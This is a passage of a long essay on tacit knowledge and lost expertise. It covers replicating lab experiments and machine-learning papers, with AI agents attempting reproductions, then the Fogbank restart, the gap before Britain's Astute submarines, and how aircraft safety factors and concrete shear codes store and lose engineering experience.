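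In July 1999 an Australian group briefly mentioned that it had independently repeated the Russian result, using tungsten wire, which suggests that contact was not strictly necessary. The success in Glasgow was also not a controlled test. The crystal, the thread, the grease and the number of hours spent had all changed, and Collins's account does not show how much each contributed.

### Why the Glasgow group kept going

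The visits gave the Glasgow physicists confidence as well as technique. After a few days in Moscow they were sure that the Russian results were right, although they had not seen one, and they stayed sure through months of failure and the trouble with the wrong crystal. Their leader told Collins that Checkhov correctly predicted whether small changes to the apparatus would help or hurt. Collins concluded that successful repetition leads to trust, but also that "trust leads to successful repetition", because people who doubt a result stop trying too soon.

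This kind of trust could also keep people working on an effect that doesn't exist. Collins remarked that the same run of failures and excuses would almost count as disproof of a paranormal claim. The $Q$ measurements were different because many faults in the apparatus can lower $Q$ but very few can raise it, so a single high reading from an honest laboratory is stronger evidence than many low ones. Glasgow therefore had a reason to persist that didn't rest on Checkhov's character. Where errors can create an effect as easily as hide it, liking and respecting the people who reported it is a poor reason to believe them.

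Collins proposed that papers should include a few lines on how hard an experiment was. His sample entry described a first success after 17 months and about 165 day-long runs, with later samples taking about seven two-hour runs each, with a range of 1 to 13. Suppose each run independently has a one-in-seven chance of working. A laboratory that does everything right but gives up after three runs will then fail $(6/7)^3$, or 63%, of the time. It needs 15 runs for a 90% chance of at least one success. A reader who knows how many runs to expect can tell ordinary bad luck from a sign that something is wrong. Collins admitted that such an entry would look like weakness under the present conventions of scientific writing.

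### Protocols in psychology

Collins's cases are old, and scientists now publish far more detail. In *Replication After Collins* (2025), Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues looked at whether the extra detail has helped. They followed 16 Dutch projects, mostly in psychology, whose teams had won grants to repeat well-known studies. They interviewed all the lead researchers and about 20 others, and watched the work in six of the projects.

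Many of the researchers expected to follow the original protocol but couldn't. One said that she read something different in it each time. Another praised the original paper's detail but said that her team could not have repeated the analysis without talking to its authors. New protocols had gaps too. The manager of a laboratory in several large projects had to contact the people who had written the projects' protocols, and once went through one with them on a video call. Some skills also needed practice. A research assistant copied her supervisor to learn to be "strict and cold" enough to stress her subjects. The supervisor also liked trainees to go through the experiment as subjects first.

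Brenninkmeijer and colleagues sorted their material partly under headings taken from Collins, so their similar findings are not surprising. But the complaints from the researchers they studied were specific and contradicted what those researchers had expected.

Psychologists also face a problem that the laser builders didn't, which Collins called the *experimenters' regress*. In a disputed field, scientists can't tell whether an experiment was done well until they know what result it should give, and they need the experiment to find that out. Nobody argues about whether a TEA laser works, because a working one can make the laboratory wall smoke. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, argue that scientists get out of the regress by judging one another's skill and trustworthiness, and that this judgment is itself tacit. The Dutch teams tried to avoid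 the problem by agreeing in advance what would count as success. In one case, where the original study had reported that 98% of people behaved as predicted, the team argued over whether to require 75% or 50% and settled on 75%. This moved the argument earlier but did not always end it. One group agreed on its data but still debated at length whether to call the result a replication.

A laboratory's reason for copying a result also affects whether it succeeds. *Self-correction in science* (Peterson and Panofsky, 2021) distinguishes diagnostic replication, which tests whether a claim is true, from integrative replication, which scientists do to use the result in their own work. The laser builders mostly wanted a laser, so they had good reason to keep asking for help until they had one. A sceptic testing a claim has less reason to persist, and the original authors can always attribute a failure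 to the sceptic's lack of skill.

### Machine-learning papers from the text alone

Machine learning results should be easier to reproduce, because the experiments run on computers, with no apparatus to adjust by hand, and the code is a complete set of instructions. People can often manage even without the code. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a long-running effort by Edward Raff, who reproduced 162 of 255 papers, nearly two-thirds, without using the original code. Collins, by contrast, found nobody who had built the laser from written sources alone.

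Researchers have since set the same task for AI agents, programs that can write code and run experiments by themselves. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave agents 20 recent papers and barred them from the authors' code. The best agent earned an average of 21.0% of the available marks. On three of the papers, people with doctoral-level training scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6%. Those models are now long out of date. Starace and colleagues had to supplement each paper with clarifications from its authors, so neither the agents nor the people were working from the published text alone.

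Salunkhe and colleagues sorted 100 papers from a 2025 conference by what their authors had released, and ran four AI agents once on each. For papers that released the code, the data and the trained model, the best agent reproduced 41% of the main results. The best rate was 27% without the trained model and 15% without the code. The study left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, so these rates probably understate what AI can do. The drop from 41% to 15% is more informative, but missing code may not explain all of it, because authors who release their code may also write clearer papers or run simpler experiments.

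Missing information can't be the whole explanation, because the agents usually failed even when they had everything they needed. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to rebuild a method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. Failed runs used on average only 29% of the computing time allowed. Skipping these checks looks a lot like the Glasgow group's old habit of accepting the morning's reading, and a longer paper would not have prevented it. In another 76 runs, the agent carried out the right experiment but got a different number from the paper's. Nobody had tried to reproduce these papers by hand for comparison, so it is unclear how many of these mismatches were due to chance, hardware differences or errors in the papers.

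*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a set of tests from UniPat AI, covers 93 computer-based experiments, mostly outside machine learning, in areas from antennas to chemistry. The best AI agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, earned 59% of the marks on average but fully reproduced only 13 experiments. For 71 of the experiments, no agent managed a full reproduction, although a specialist had already built a working version of all 93. The papers leave out settings such as numerical tolerances, which someone trained in the field knows how to choose. People across the discipline share this missing knowledge, so a reader may be able to learn it without visiting the laboratory that wrote the paper.

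Some results are more encouraging. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) gave an agent a written procedure for replicating papers and published its work on twelve cases, though they also sent it follow-up instructions. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports substantial accuracy, but its agents had the original data and code, which makes the task much easier than working from the text.

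Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes the largest trial, a 19-day event in 2026 at which 1,221 participants used coding agents to check 2,226 papers from a machine-learning conference. They confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and reproduced 266 papers in full. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and reviewers later overturned some of the claimed refutations. Abid concluded that people still have to look for flawed assumptions and judge results that can't be settled with numbers.

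## Can an organisation forget how to make what it has documented?

The laser builders and the Glasgow physicists could visit or telephone someone who had already succeeded. An organisation that restarts production after years often can't, because the people who did the work have retired. It still has their files, but these may leave out something essential. The makers may never have known that it mattered, like the experimenters whose useful habits went unnoticed. They may have known but not written it down, or written for colleagues who could fill in the gaps and who have since left too.

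### The textbook that one designer gave up on

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in the *American Journal of Sociology* that nuclear weapons could be partly "uninvented" if people stopped designing them for long enough. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories about how designers work. The interviews covered only unclassified matters. The article is also a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

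The laboratories had detailed computer models, but the designers said these were approximations. Staff corrected them against the results of full tests, and a model sometimes gave the right answer for reasons nobody understood. Knowing when to trust a model took judgment, which newcomers acquired by working beside senior designers. Interviewees thought a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, and another about seventy. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and failed, because the subject was "too dynamic".

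The factories also depended on unwritten knowledge. Specifications were never exact enough to guarantee identical copies, and production workers learned to fill the gaps but had not recorded how. The computer models were recorded, but they took experience to interpret and left out some physics that nobody had worked out.

These witnesses had an interest in the answer. Some were fighting a proposed ban on nuclear tests, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that part of the testimony might be an elite group's attempt to justify its own existence. One author's failure to write a textbook is also weak evidence that nobody could write one.

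An earlier pause in testing is better evidence. Older interviewees remembered a voluntary halt that began in 1958 and lasted three years. Some senior staff left during it, and those who remained came to rely more on their calculations. One interviewee said that young people "really believe them if the old timers have left". After testing resumed, a test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. It is unclear how much the loss of experienced people contributed to this error and how much the lack of tests did. But staff had grown more confident in their calculations while they had no tests to check them, which suggests that an organisation may not notice that it is losing its judgment.

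The strongest objection to their argument is that other countries have built nuclear weapons without much help from people who had done it before. By the mid-1990s, five countries besides the United States had tested them successfully, and three more were widely thought to be able to make them. MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that these countries had largely reinvented the weapons. Even the Soviet and British teams, who began by trying to copy an American design, had to work out much of it for themselves.

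The wartime American project shows how easily people underestimate that work. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. In a summary for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi explained that physicists had underestimated the engineering.

Their reply has a weakness, because producing the nuclear material took far more money and staff than designing the weapons. The size of these programmes is therefore weak evidence of how hard it was to recover the designers' judgment. MacKenzie and Spinardi also conceded that a later attempt could be easier than the first, since people would know it was possible and could borrow skills from related industries. Their evidence supports the claim that a country which stopped would have to relearn a good deal, but not the claim that it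 couldn't relearn it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, accordingly treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, along with changes to materials, institutions and governance.

### Too pure to work

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed more of it to refurbish a type called the W76. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later investigated what went wrong. Its report, *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), found that NNSA had few records from when the material was made in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. NNSA had also dismantled the factory, apart from a small pilot plant.

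In 2000 the agency identified Fogbank as one of the programme's highest risks, and it planned to open a new factory by March 2005 so that staff would have two years to relearn the process. Staff practised in the pilot plant until 2003, when the agency moved the money to other programmes. They resumed in 2004 but did less than planned, and the new factory opened about a year late. In March 2007 staff found problems in the final batches, and an emergency effort did not fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was finished a year late.

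GAO put the cost at $69 million. Solving the production problems cost $22 million, developing a substitute material cost $23 million, and keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby cost $24 million. The total was about 2% of the $3.1 billion that the agency then expected the W76 programme to cost.

Los Alamos published its own explanation in 2009, in the article "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts that staff had rebuilt the process from historical records, but the new product was purer than the old one, and the material needed the old level of impurity to work properly. They had to change the process to make the product less pure, and got it approved in 2008.

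The original makers had apparently never known that the impurity mattered. Their process left it in, so they had no chance to see what would happen without it and could not have recorded its importance. This is partly an inference, since few records are left and somebody may have known without writing it down. But if nobody knew, interviewing the retired staff would not have revealed the problem either. A veteran could have prevented it only by accident, by insisting on doing everything the old way. A sample of the old material would have been more useful than a fuller manual, because chemists can measure features of a sample that its makers never noticed.

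In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said that it had never lost the recipe, but conceded that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the restart. Its claim about the recipe may be literally true, since the staff had historical records to work from, but having a recipe is not always enough to make the product.

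Poor management could also explain the delay. GAO noted that the late opening of the factory matched the delay to the whole programme almost exactly, and a commentator at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read its report as an account of poor planning and incompetence. This explanation is compatible with lost knowledge. The late opening used up half the time set aside for relearning the process, but an organisation that still knew the process would not have needed two years to relearn it.

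In its own review after an earlier warhead programme, the agency had warned against the attitude that "we did it before so we can do it again". Yet in 2000 it dropped the idea of a substitute for Fogbank partly because it had made Fogbank before. Managers did not act on the lesson even though it was written down and easy to understand.

Whole archives can go unused in the same way. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made warhead parts from 1952 to 1989, documented everything it did. When the plant closed after federal agents raided it, the records went into a vault and people nearly forgot about them.

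Both sides of the argument over designing new nuclear warheads have cited Fogbank, but one material that took a few years to recover can't settle it. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* reports that people used the loss as a reason to design new warheads. The group takes the recovery as evidence that the existing programmes are good enough.

### Twenty years between submarines

Britain kept operating nuclear submarines throughout the 1990s but had stopped designing them. Almost 20 years separated the design of the Vanguard class from that of its successor, the Astute. RAND, an American research organisation, studied the consequences for the Ministry of Defence in *Learning from Experience* (2011).

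Employment at the Barrow shipyard, which had built nearly all of Britain's nuclear submarines, fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. The yard turned to surface ships, and its remaining designers had to divide their time between two of those projects and the Astute. The ministry also shed expertise, cutting its oversight staff at the yard from about 50 people for the Vanguard to four for the Astute. Many suppliers had left the industry, so parts that the designers planned to reuse were no longer available.

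The ministry signed the contract in 1997. By mid-2002 it estimated that the programme was at least three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget.

Barrow's older drawings gave little detail, so craftsmen needed long experience to decide how to build from them. For the Astute, new design software produced far more detailed drawings, which included the steps to follow. The added detail might have made up for the lost experience, but at first it caused more delay. Workers who were used to deciding for themselves had to learn to follow the drawings, and designers had to adapt the drawings to what the workers needed.

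Other knowledge, such as how to manage a complicated build and check its quality, had left with the people who had it. Barrow also needed knowledge it had never had. The ministry had previously been responsible for the overall design, and the contractor took over that job without having done it before. Few British designers had used the new kind of software, and the yard's version, which it had used for simple surface ships, could not cope with a densely packed submarine. The ministry had expected the software to save labour, but it raised costs. Losing experienced people did not create this second set of gaps, though more such people might have spotted the problems sooner.

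Some of the missing knowledge was still available in Britain. Workers at the Plymouth dockyard repaired and refuelled the navy's submarines, but they now worked for a different private company, and nobody brought them into the testing of the Astute. RAND thought involving them could have prevented some of the problems.

In 2003, help came from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. About 100 of its experienced designers and managers set up the design software, produced detailed drawings and taught the yard newer building methods. Only about a dozen of them worked at Barrow. The rest stayed in America and sent their work over a secure data link. Much of what Barrow needed could therefore be put into drawings, as long as people with the right experience made them. An Electric Boat employee eventually took charge of the project at the yard, and the ministry increased its staff there to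 more than 30. The navy commissioned HMS *Astute* in August 2010.

The design work began to make progress after the Americans arrived, but the ministry also renegotiated the contract that year, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to them. The original contract had set about 13,000 technical requirements, some of them contradictory, and tied payments to measures such as the length of pipe installed. The yard therefore fitted pipe before the design was finished and later had to rip it out. An experienced workforce might have done the same if paid that way.

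### Is it cheaper to remember or relearn?

Hiring experienced people worked for the Astute because Electric Boat had kept designing and building submarines. For Fogbank, there may have been no expert to hire who knew about the impurity, so the agency had to find the cause through technical investigation. An organisation that doesn't know why its restart is failing may need to try both hiring and investigation.

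There is some evidence that continuous practice avoids the problem. Barrow built the Vanguard submarines, which followed a steady run of earlier classes, within their approved budgets. But the ministry was also supervising the yard much more closely then. Continuous practice doesn't guarantee learning, either. Several people told RAND that Barrow was failing to apply lessons from the first Astute to the later boats, although it was building them at the same time.

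Maintaining a skill can also be expensive. The $24 million that the Fogbank delay added at the assembly plant paid for about a year of standby, including keeping technicians in practice. If keeping Fogbank production going had cost only a quarter as much, $6 million a year, the bill would have reached $69 million in eleven and a half years, roughly as long as production had been stopped when the agency decided to restart it. The $6 million is only a guess, but the example shows that letting a skill lapse can be a reasonable choice if the organisation budgets for relearning it. RAND came to a similar view, saying that the ministry should have allowed for the cost and delay of Britain's gap, but not that Britain should have avoided the gap.

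The U.S. Naval Institute (2012) recommends that submarine builders "document, learn, remember, use" the lessons of past programmes and record the circumstances in which each lesson arose. Later readers need that context to judge whether a lesson still applies. The advice is sensible but covers only lessons that somebody has noticed. To guard against an unnoticed problem like the Fogbank impurity, an organisation would also have to keep samples and occasionally make a new batch.

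These cases don't show how often organisations forget. GAO and RAND studied programmes that had run into difficulty, and a factory that restarts smoothly rarely attracts an inquiry. New projects also run late in organisations that have never stopped work, so a delay after a break may have other causes. A fairer test would compare the delays in every restart in an industry with those in similar projects by teams that had kept working.

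Such a list would also include Britain's gap of about 20 years in designing diesel submarines, which ended with the Upholder class in the 1980s. RAND's history mentions that restart only in passing. Even if it went smoothly, that would not show that the gap before the Astute was harmless, because British designers had kept working on nuclear submarines during the diesel gap.

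## How do safety factors and design codes store experience, and what do they lose?

Barrow's craftsmen took much of their experience with them when they left the shipyard. Engineers try to prevent such losses by writing experience into design codes, so that someone who has never seen a roof collapse can still design a safe one. A code has to be short enough to use, so it usually gives a required number without most of the reasoning behind it. The number stays useful as long as people build the kind of structure it came from. If they start building something different, they need to know the limits within which the number is valid, but they may have forgotten those limits by then.

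### One factor or several

The simplest such number is the safety factor. Until the 1960s, American building codes applied it through an *allowable stress* (stress is force per unit of area). This limit was the stress at which the material fails or permanently stretches, divided by the safety factor. Designers calculated the stresses that the expected loads would cause and kept them below the limit. NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a retrospective by the engineer Bruce Ellingwood, gives the example of a limit set at 60% of the stress at which the material permanently stretches, which implies a safety factor of 5/3. Committees chose such figures from past experience, and nobody knew what risk of failure they implied.

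A single factor treats all loads alike, although engineers can predict the weight of a building's own floors much better than the weight of what people will put on them. *Load and resistance factor design* gives each source of uncertainty its own number. The designer has to satisfy

$$\phi R_n \ \ge\ \sum_i \gamma_i Q_i .$$

Here $R_n$ is the calculated strength and each $Q_i$ is a load. The load factors $\gamma_i$ are usually above 1, and the resistance factor $\phi$ is below 1. Under a common American rule, engineers multiply the building's own weight by 1.2 and the load from its use by 1.6, and separately check 1.4 times the weight alone.

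Suppose the total load is 100 and $\phi$ is 0.9. The required strength is 140 if the building's own weight makes up 90 of that load, and 173 if it makes up only 10. A single factor of 5/3 gives 167 in both cases, which is more than the newer rule requires in the first case and less than it requires in the second.

### Same safety factor, different risk

To choose these factors sensibly, a committee needs some measure of how safe a design is. The usual one is the *reliability index*, written $\beta$. Strength and load both vary, and the structure fails if the load turns out larger than the strength. If the two vary independently, the margin between them has an average of $\mu_R-\mu_Q$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_Q^2}$. The index is the first divided by the second:

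$$\beta = \frac{\mu_R-\mu_Q}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_Q^2}} .$$

Failure means the margin has fallen $\beta$ standard deviations below its average. If strength and load follow normal distributions, a table gives the probability of failure.

A part with a mean strength of 200 and a mean load of 100, each with a standard deviation of 20, has a reliability index of $\beta = 100/\sqrt{20^2+20^2}$, or about 3.5, and a probability of failure of about 2 in 10,000. If the manufacturer switches to a less consistent material with the same mean strength but a standard deviation of 40, the index falls to $100/\sqrt{40^2+20^2}$, or about 2.2, and the probability of failure rises to about 1.3 in 100. The safety factor is 2 in both cases, but failure is about 60 times as likely with the second material.

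These probabilities depend on rare events, and so on the assumed shape of the distributions. The article *Load and Resistance Factor Design* uses a different formula,

$$\beta = \frac{\ln(\mu_R/\mu_Q)}{\sqrt{V_R^2+V_Q^2}},$$

where each $V$ is a standard deviation divided by its mean. For the first part in the example, this gives an index of 3.1 and a failure probability of about 1 in 1,000. That is five times the earlier figure, from the same means and standard deviations. Engineers seldom have enough tests to tell which shape is right at the extremes, so $\beta$ is better for comparing designs than for predicting how many will fail.

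### Calibrating to what already stands

A committee still has to decide what value of the index is safe enough. In 1980 Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell proposed common load factors for American buildings in a report for the National Bureau of Standards. They first calculated $\beta$ for beams, columns and other members that just met the existing codes, in materials from steel to timber. The results usually fell between 2 and 8. They then chose representative values: 3.0 for a building's own weight combined with loads from use or snow, 2.5 for combinations that included wind, and 1.75 for those that included earthquakes. Finally, they found load factors that would produce roughly those values. Engineers call this procedure *calibration*.

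With normal distributions, the three targets correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 700, 1 in 160 and 1 in 25. The last figure, which looks alarming, describes what the existing codes delivered when the four engineers ran them through the new formula. It was not based on any argument about how much earthquake risk people should accept. The new numbers thus contain the judgment of earlier committees, but they look more objective than the old ones because a calculation produced them.

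Calibration is still a reasonable place to start. Buildings rarely collapse, so existing practice must be at least partly sound. Calibration also exposes inherited judgments to criticism, since nobody could see how differently the old codes treated wind and earthquakes until someone calculated an index for each. The report left the committees for each material free to aim higher or lower.

But a building that has stood for thirty years may never have been through the storm or earthquake it was meant to survive. An average over satisfactory practice can also hide a group of unsafe structures, as happened with thick concrete slabs.

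### Where the aircraft factor of 1.5 came from

American regulations require an aircraft's structure to withstand 1.5 times its *limit load*, roughly the highest load its designers expect in service. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, reports that many engineers working on major components did not know where the factor came from or misunderstood its purpose. In a 1978 history for the US Air Force, *Factor of Safety*, Muller and Schmid had already called the origin of the 1.5 "largely unknown" even to engineers who used it often. They relied on historical notes by two people who had been involved, A. Epstein of the Army Air Corps and F. R. Shanley of the civil aviation authority.

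In the 1920s designers generally assumed that their aircraft had a safety factor of about 2, but pilots were flying with much smaller margins. In 1924 James Doolittle pulled up sharply in a fighter and recorded a load of 7.8 times its weight. Its designers had planned for 8.5 times, so the real safety factor on that flight was about 1.1.

Tests in 1930 did little to settle what the factor should be. Engineers measured loads on a fighter's tail that reached two-thirds of the design loads. One report assumed a factor of 2 and concluded that the design loads were too low. A second report assumed a factor of 1.5, which fitted the same measurements. Muller and Schmid point out that neither value had statistical support.

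Opinion moved towards a safety factor of 1.5 because pilots regularly flew aircraft to two-thirds of their design loads without damaging them. The Air Corps adopted the factor for tails in 1930 and for whole aircraft in 1934. Shanley favoured it because a factor of 2 would have lowered the loads pilots were allowed to reach. Epstein later described the 1.5 factor as an opinion about what service flying was like. The figure was therefore based on experience, although nobody had derived it from a theory. In a more recent experiment, people similarly improved a wheel without understanding why it went faster.

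People soon forgot the reasons for the rule. In 1939, five years after the Air Corps adopted it, the head of its structures branch seriously considered lowering the factor. He believed the factor was the ratio of the stress that breaks a metal to the stress that permanently stretches it, and this ratio was lower in newer aluminium alloys. He dropped the idea after hearing that the factor covered many uncertainties, including metal fatigue and inaccurate stress analysis. People kept repeating the aluminium explanation anyway. One alloy that came into use in the 1930s did have a ratio of about 1.5, but the alloy already in use would have given 1.7, and Epstein said that the new metal had supported the choice without determining it.

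Engineers still disagree about what the factor is for. Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, say that it covers unexpected loads in service, excessive bending of the structure and parts that are slightly thin but within tolerance, but not errors in analysis (including computer analysis), poor design, variable materials or bad workmanship. This contradicts the explanation that saved the factor in 1939. A bulletin on drones, *Factor of Uncertainty for Unmanned Air Vehicles (UAV)*, renames it the factor of uncertainty and says that it compensates for various design and manufacturing issues.

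Everyone can use the same safety factor without agreeing on what it covers, but they may then count the same margin twice. An analyst may rely on it to cover a rough calculation while a pilot relies on it to cover a violent gust, each assuming that the full 50% is available.

Spacecraft engineers also used a safety factor outside the conditions that justified it. The factor, 1.4, came from a study of the booster for the X-20, a planned Air Force spaceplane. Its originators meant it to be used with a second factor of 1.1 against permanent stretching, but NASA programmes later accepted 1.4 with no extra margin against stretching. Engineers added other safeguards, such as updating the flight software on launch day to limit the loads, so the change was not simply careless. In the 1990s a group of structural engineers from across the agency also agreed on 1.4 as a minimum.

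The factor of 2.0 for untested parts is a more worrying case. Early in the Space Shuttle programme, engineers agreed that using this factor could justify modifying certain military payloads without another test, because the payloads had already passed one. Some other projects used it for particular untested structures. Its use then spread until people treated it as general permission to skip testing, which Zipay and colleagues call unacceptable. A high factor doesn't help if the designer has misunderstood how the load travels through the structure.

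Zipay and colleagues note that many university courses leave out the origin and use of the safety factor, so engineers learn it on the job and pass it "from engineer to engineer". Engineers evidently learned the number this way better than they learned its limits. This way of learning had the same weakness among the laser builders, who passed on the belief that electrodes had to be extremely accurate.

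Forgetting the reasons for the 1.5 safety factor has not made airliners dangerous, because engineers can keep using it on similar aircraft without knowing why it was chosen. They need the reasons when they want to change it. Zipay and colleagues calculate that lowering the factor to 1.4 would save about 4% of an aircraft's structural weight, though that figure comes from a study of aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950. To decide whether the saving is worth it, an engineer has to know which dangers the lost margin guarded against.

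### Small beams and thick slabs

Concrete resists crushing well but cracks easily when pulled, so builders put steel bars along a beam to help it resist bending. A beam can also fail in *shear*, when a slanting crack opens and the concrete on one side slides past the other. Steel loops called stirrups can hold such a crack together, but they add expense and labour, so designers often prefer to rely on the concrete alone.

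In the 1950s the US Air Force built warehouses to a common design at many of its bases. UNC Charlotte describes how two of them failed. In August 1955, about 370 square metres of roof fell at a depot in Shelby, Ohio, while carrying only its own weight. In September 1956, about 560 square metres fell at Robins Air Force Base in Georgia. Both designs met the codes of the day. Expansion joints had apparently locked, so tension built up in the girders as they shrank and changed temperature. The concrete cracked and could then carry almost no shear.

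Many designers at the time put continuous top bars and closely spaced stirrups in such beams, although the code didn't require them. In Ohio the break crossed no stirrups. A designer who did only what the code required would therefore have missed some of the trade's good practice. Still, the custom might not have saved the roofs, since the Georgia warehouse had top bars and a few stirrups and fell anyway. The cause is also disputed. A later article, *Inflection points as statical supports are responsible for structural failure*, attributes the failure to the points where the bending of the Ohio girders changed direction.

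In Anderson (1957), in *Rigid Frame Failures*, the engineer Boyd Anderson admitted that his profession did not fully understand how concrete carries shear. The American Concrete Institute (ACI), which writes the main American code for concrete, tightened its rules. In 1963, after a decade of research, it adopted new formulas, of which the simplest was

$$V_c = 2\sqrt{f'_c}\;b\,d .$$

$V_c$ is the shear force in pounds that the concrete can carry, $f'_c$ is its crushing strength in pounds per square inch, $b$ is the width of the beam in inches, and $d$ is its effective depth in inches, measured down to the main steel. Under this formula, doubling the depth doubles the shear force the concrete can carry.

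The beams behind the formula had an average effective depth of only 340 millimetres, according to *Shear Behaviour of Thick Slabs* (Collins, Quach and Bentz, 2020). (This is the structural engineer Michael Collins, not the sociologist Harry Collins.) Deeper beams are weaker for their size, which engineers call the *size effect*. The rough faces of a crack lock together and carry shear across it, but less well as the crack widens. A slab twice as thick as another has cracks about twice as wide at mid-depth, so it fails at a lower stress. In a published discussion of the 1962 report behind the formula, Johannes Moe suggested that wider cracks carry less shear, but engineers did not yet appreciate that depth also makes cracks wider.

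In 1967 G. N. J. Kani warned of the size effect in the ACI's own journal, publishing evidence for it under the title "How Safe are Our Large Reinforced Concrete Beams?" In 1999 two other engineers used almost the same title for a paper in the same journal. The 2014 code still had essentially the 1963 rules.

To test the rules, Collins and colleagues built a strip of slab 4 metres thick, with 19 metres between its supports, and loaded it until it broke. The 2014 American code predicted that the part without stirrups would fail at 2,615 kilonewtons, but it failed at 685. The Canadian code, which allowed for the size effect, predicted 675. The slab hardly bent before it failed, so people using a building with such a slab might get little warning.

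The ACI finally changed the rule in 2019. Moehle (2019) linked the change to concerns in the industry about thick slabs and deep beams, which were becoming more common. For members without a minimum amount of stirrups, the new formula includes the factor

$$\lambda_s = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+d/10}} \le 1 ,$$

with $d$ in inches. At a depth of 340 millimetres it takes off only about 8% of the calculated strength, but for the 4-metre strip it takes off about 65%. The new formula also gives less credit to concrete with little steel along its length. It would have predicted failure of the strip at 394 kilonewtons, which is safe but very cautious.

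### Why correction took half a century

The size effect was not tacit knowledge. Kani had published it, and by 2014 both the Canadian code and the American highway bridge code allowed for it. Northwestern Engineering's *After a 35-Year Push, Bažant's Size Effect Law Adopted* describes how Zdeněk Bažant, a professor there, proposed a size factor to the ACI in 1984. It blames the delay on civil engineers' lack of training in fracture mechanics, the theory of how cracks grow. This account comes from Bažant's own university, and it can't be the full explanation, because Collins and colleagues derived a size effect from a different theory, which the bridge code adopted long before the ACI acted.

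Cost probably also played a part. According to Informed Infrastructure's *Code Update*, makers of precast concrete products such as tanks and underground vaults complain that the 2019 rule cuts their products' calculated shear strength by about 30 to 40%. A bad rule can last even when everyone acts rationally, because makers of small products bear much of the cost of correcting it, while the danger is greatest in very thick slabs, which used to be rare.

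Aguilar, Popok and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Evaluation of ACI 318 Strength Reduction Factor for One-Way Shear*, calculated how safe the old rule had been. Slabs with an effective depth of 45 inches (1.14 metres) and no stirrups had a reliability index between 0 and 1. Assuming normal distributions, a slab that only just met the code had a chance of failure between about one in six and one in two. Aguilar and colleagues used a large collection of test results, whereas earlier calibrations had relied on experts' estimates of how well the shear formula predicted strength.

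They still had to choose a target index, and they again looked to past practice. Engineers want shear failures to be rarer than bending failures because shear failures are sudden, so an index of 4.0 would have been ideal for beams. Aguilar and colleagues settled for 3.0, partly because engineers had not reported problems with the shear design of beams. They also excluded the thick slabs, whose record was unacceptable. The calibration therefore worked only because they could use tests to identify which part of past practice to ignore.

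Even under the 2019 rule, large members without stirrups fall short of 3.0, partly because only about 4% of shear tests have used members more than a metre deep. Until researchers test more deep members to failure, code writers will rely heavily on guesswork when they choose a margin for very thick slabs.

### Stretching a successful design

In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker described a similar pattern in four bridge failures: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907 and Tacoma Narrows in 1940. In their account, the first bridges of a new type were cautious, and some effect that their designers did not calculate was too small to matter. Later designers saw that the type worked and made it longer or lighter. Eventually the neglected effect became large enough to bring a bridge down. By then the profession had forgotten the basis of its design methods and the limits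 within which they were valid.

The neglected effect at Tacoma Narrows was that wind could set a light, slender deck moving. Thick slabs are another example, because the size effect hardly matters in a beam 340 millimetres deep but dominates in a slab 4 metres deep. Past success encourages this mistake because each bridge that stands seems to confirm the method, though it may only show that the neglected effect is still small at that size.

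Sibly and Walker chose bridges that had fallen and did not count the designs that engineers stretched without harm, so their study shows how such failures can happen but not how often they do. Four accidents are also too few to support the importance other writers have given to the gaps of about thirty years between them, roughly the time it takes one generation of engineers to replace another. In the Quebec failure, the designers also made the more ordinary mistake of lengthening the main span without properly recalculating the bridge's weight.

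NIST's retrospective concludes more modestly that setting safety margins by judgment works well while technology is stable or changes slowly. The profession then has time to learn from small problems before it builds something much larger.

### What codes do well

Engineers still have reason to trust the code over their own judgment. Before breaking the 4-metre strip, the Toronto group invited academics and practising engineers to predict the failure load, and received 66 entries. Half were between 1.5 and 5.5 times the actual load. Anyone who had applied the Canadian code would have been almost exactly right, because it included the results of research that many experienced people had evidently not absorbed.

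The test shows what a good code can do for an ordinary designer. But a single test can't show that codes usually beat experts, and the American code did badly in this one. Deriving the 1980 load factors took elaborate statistics, but the National Bureau of Standards expected designers to use only the finished numbers, so they could benefit from the research without repeating or even understanding it.

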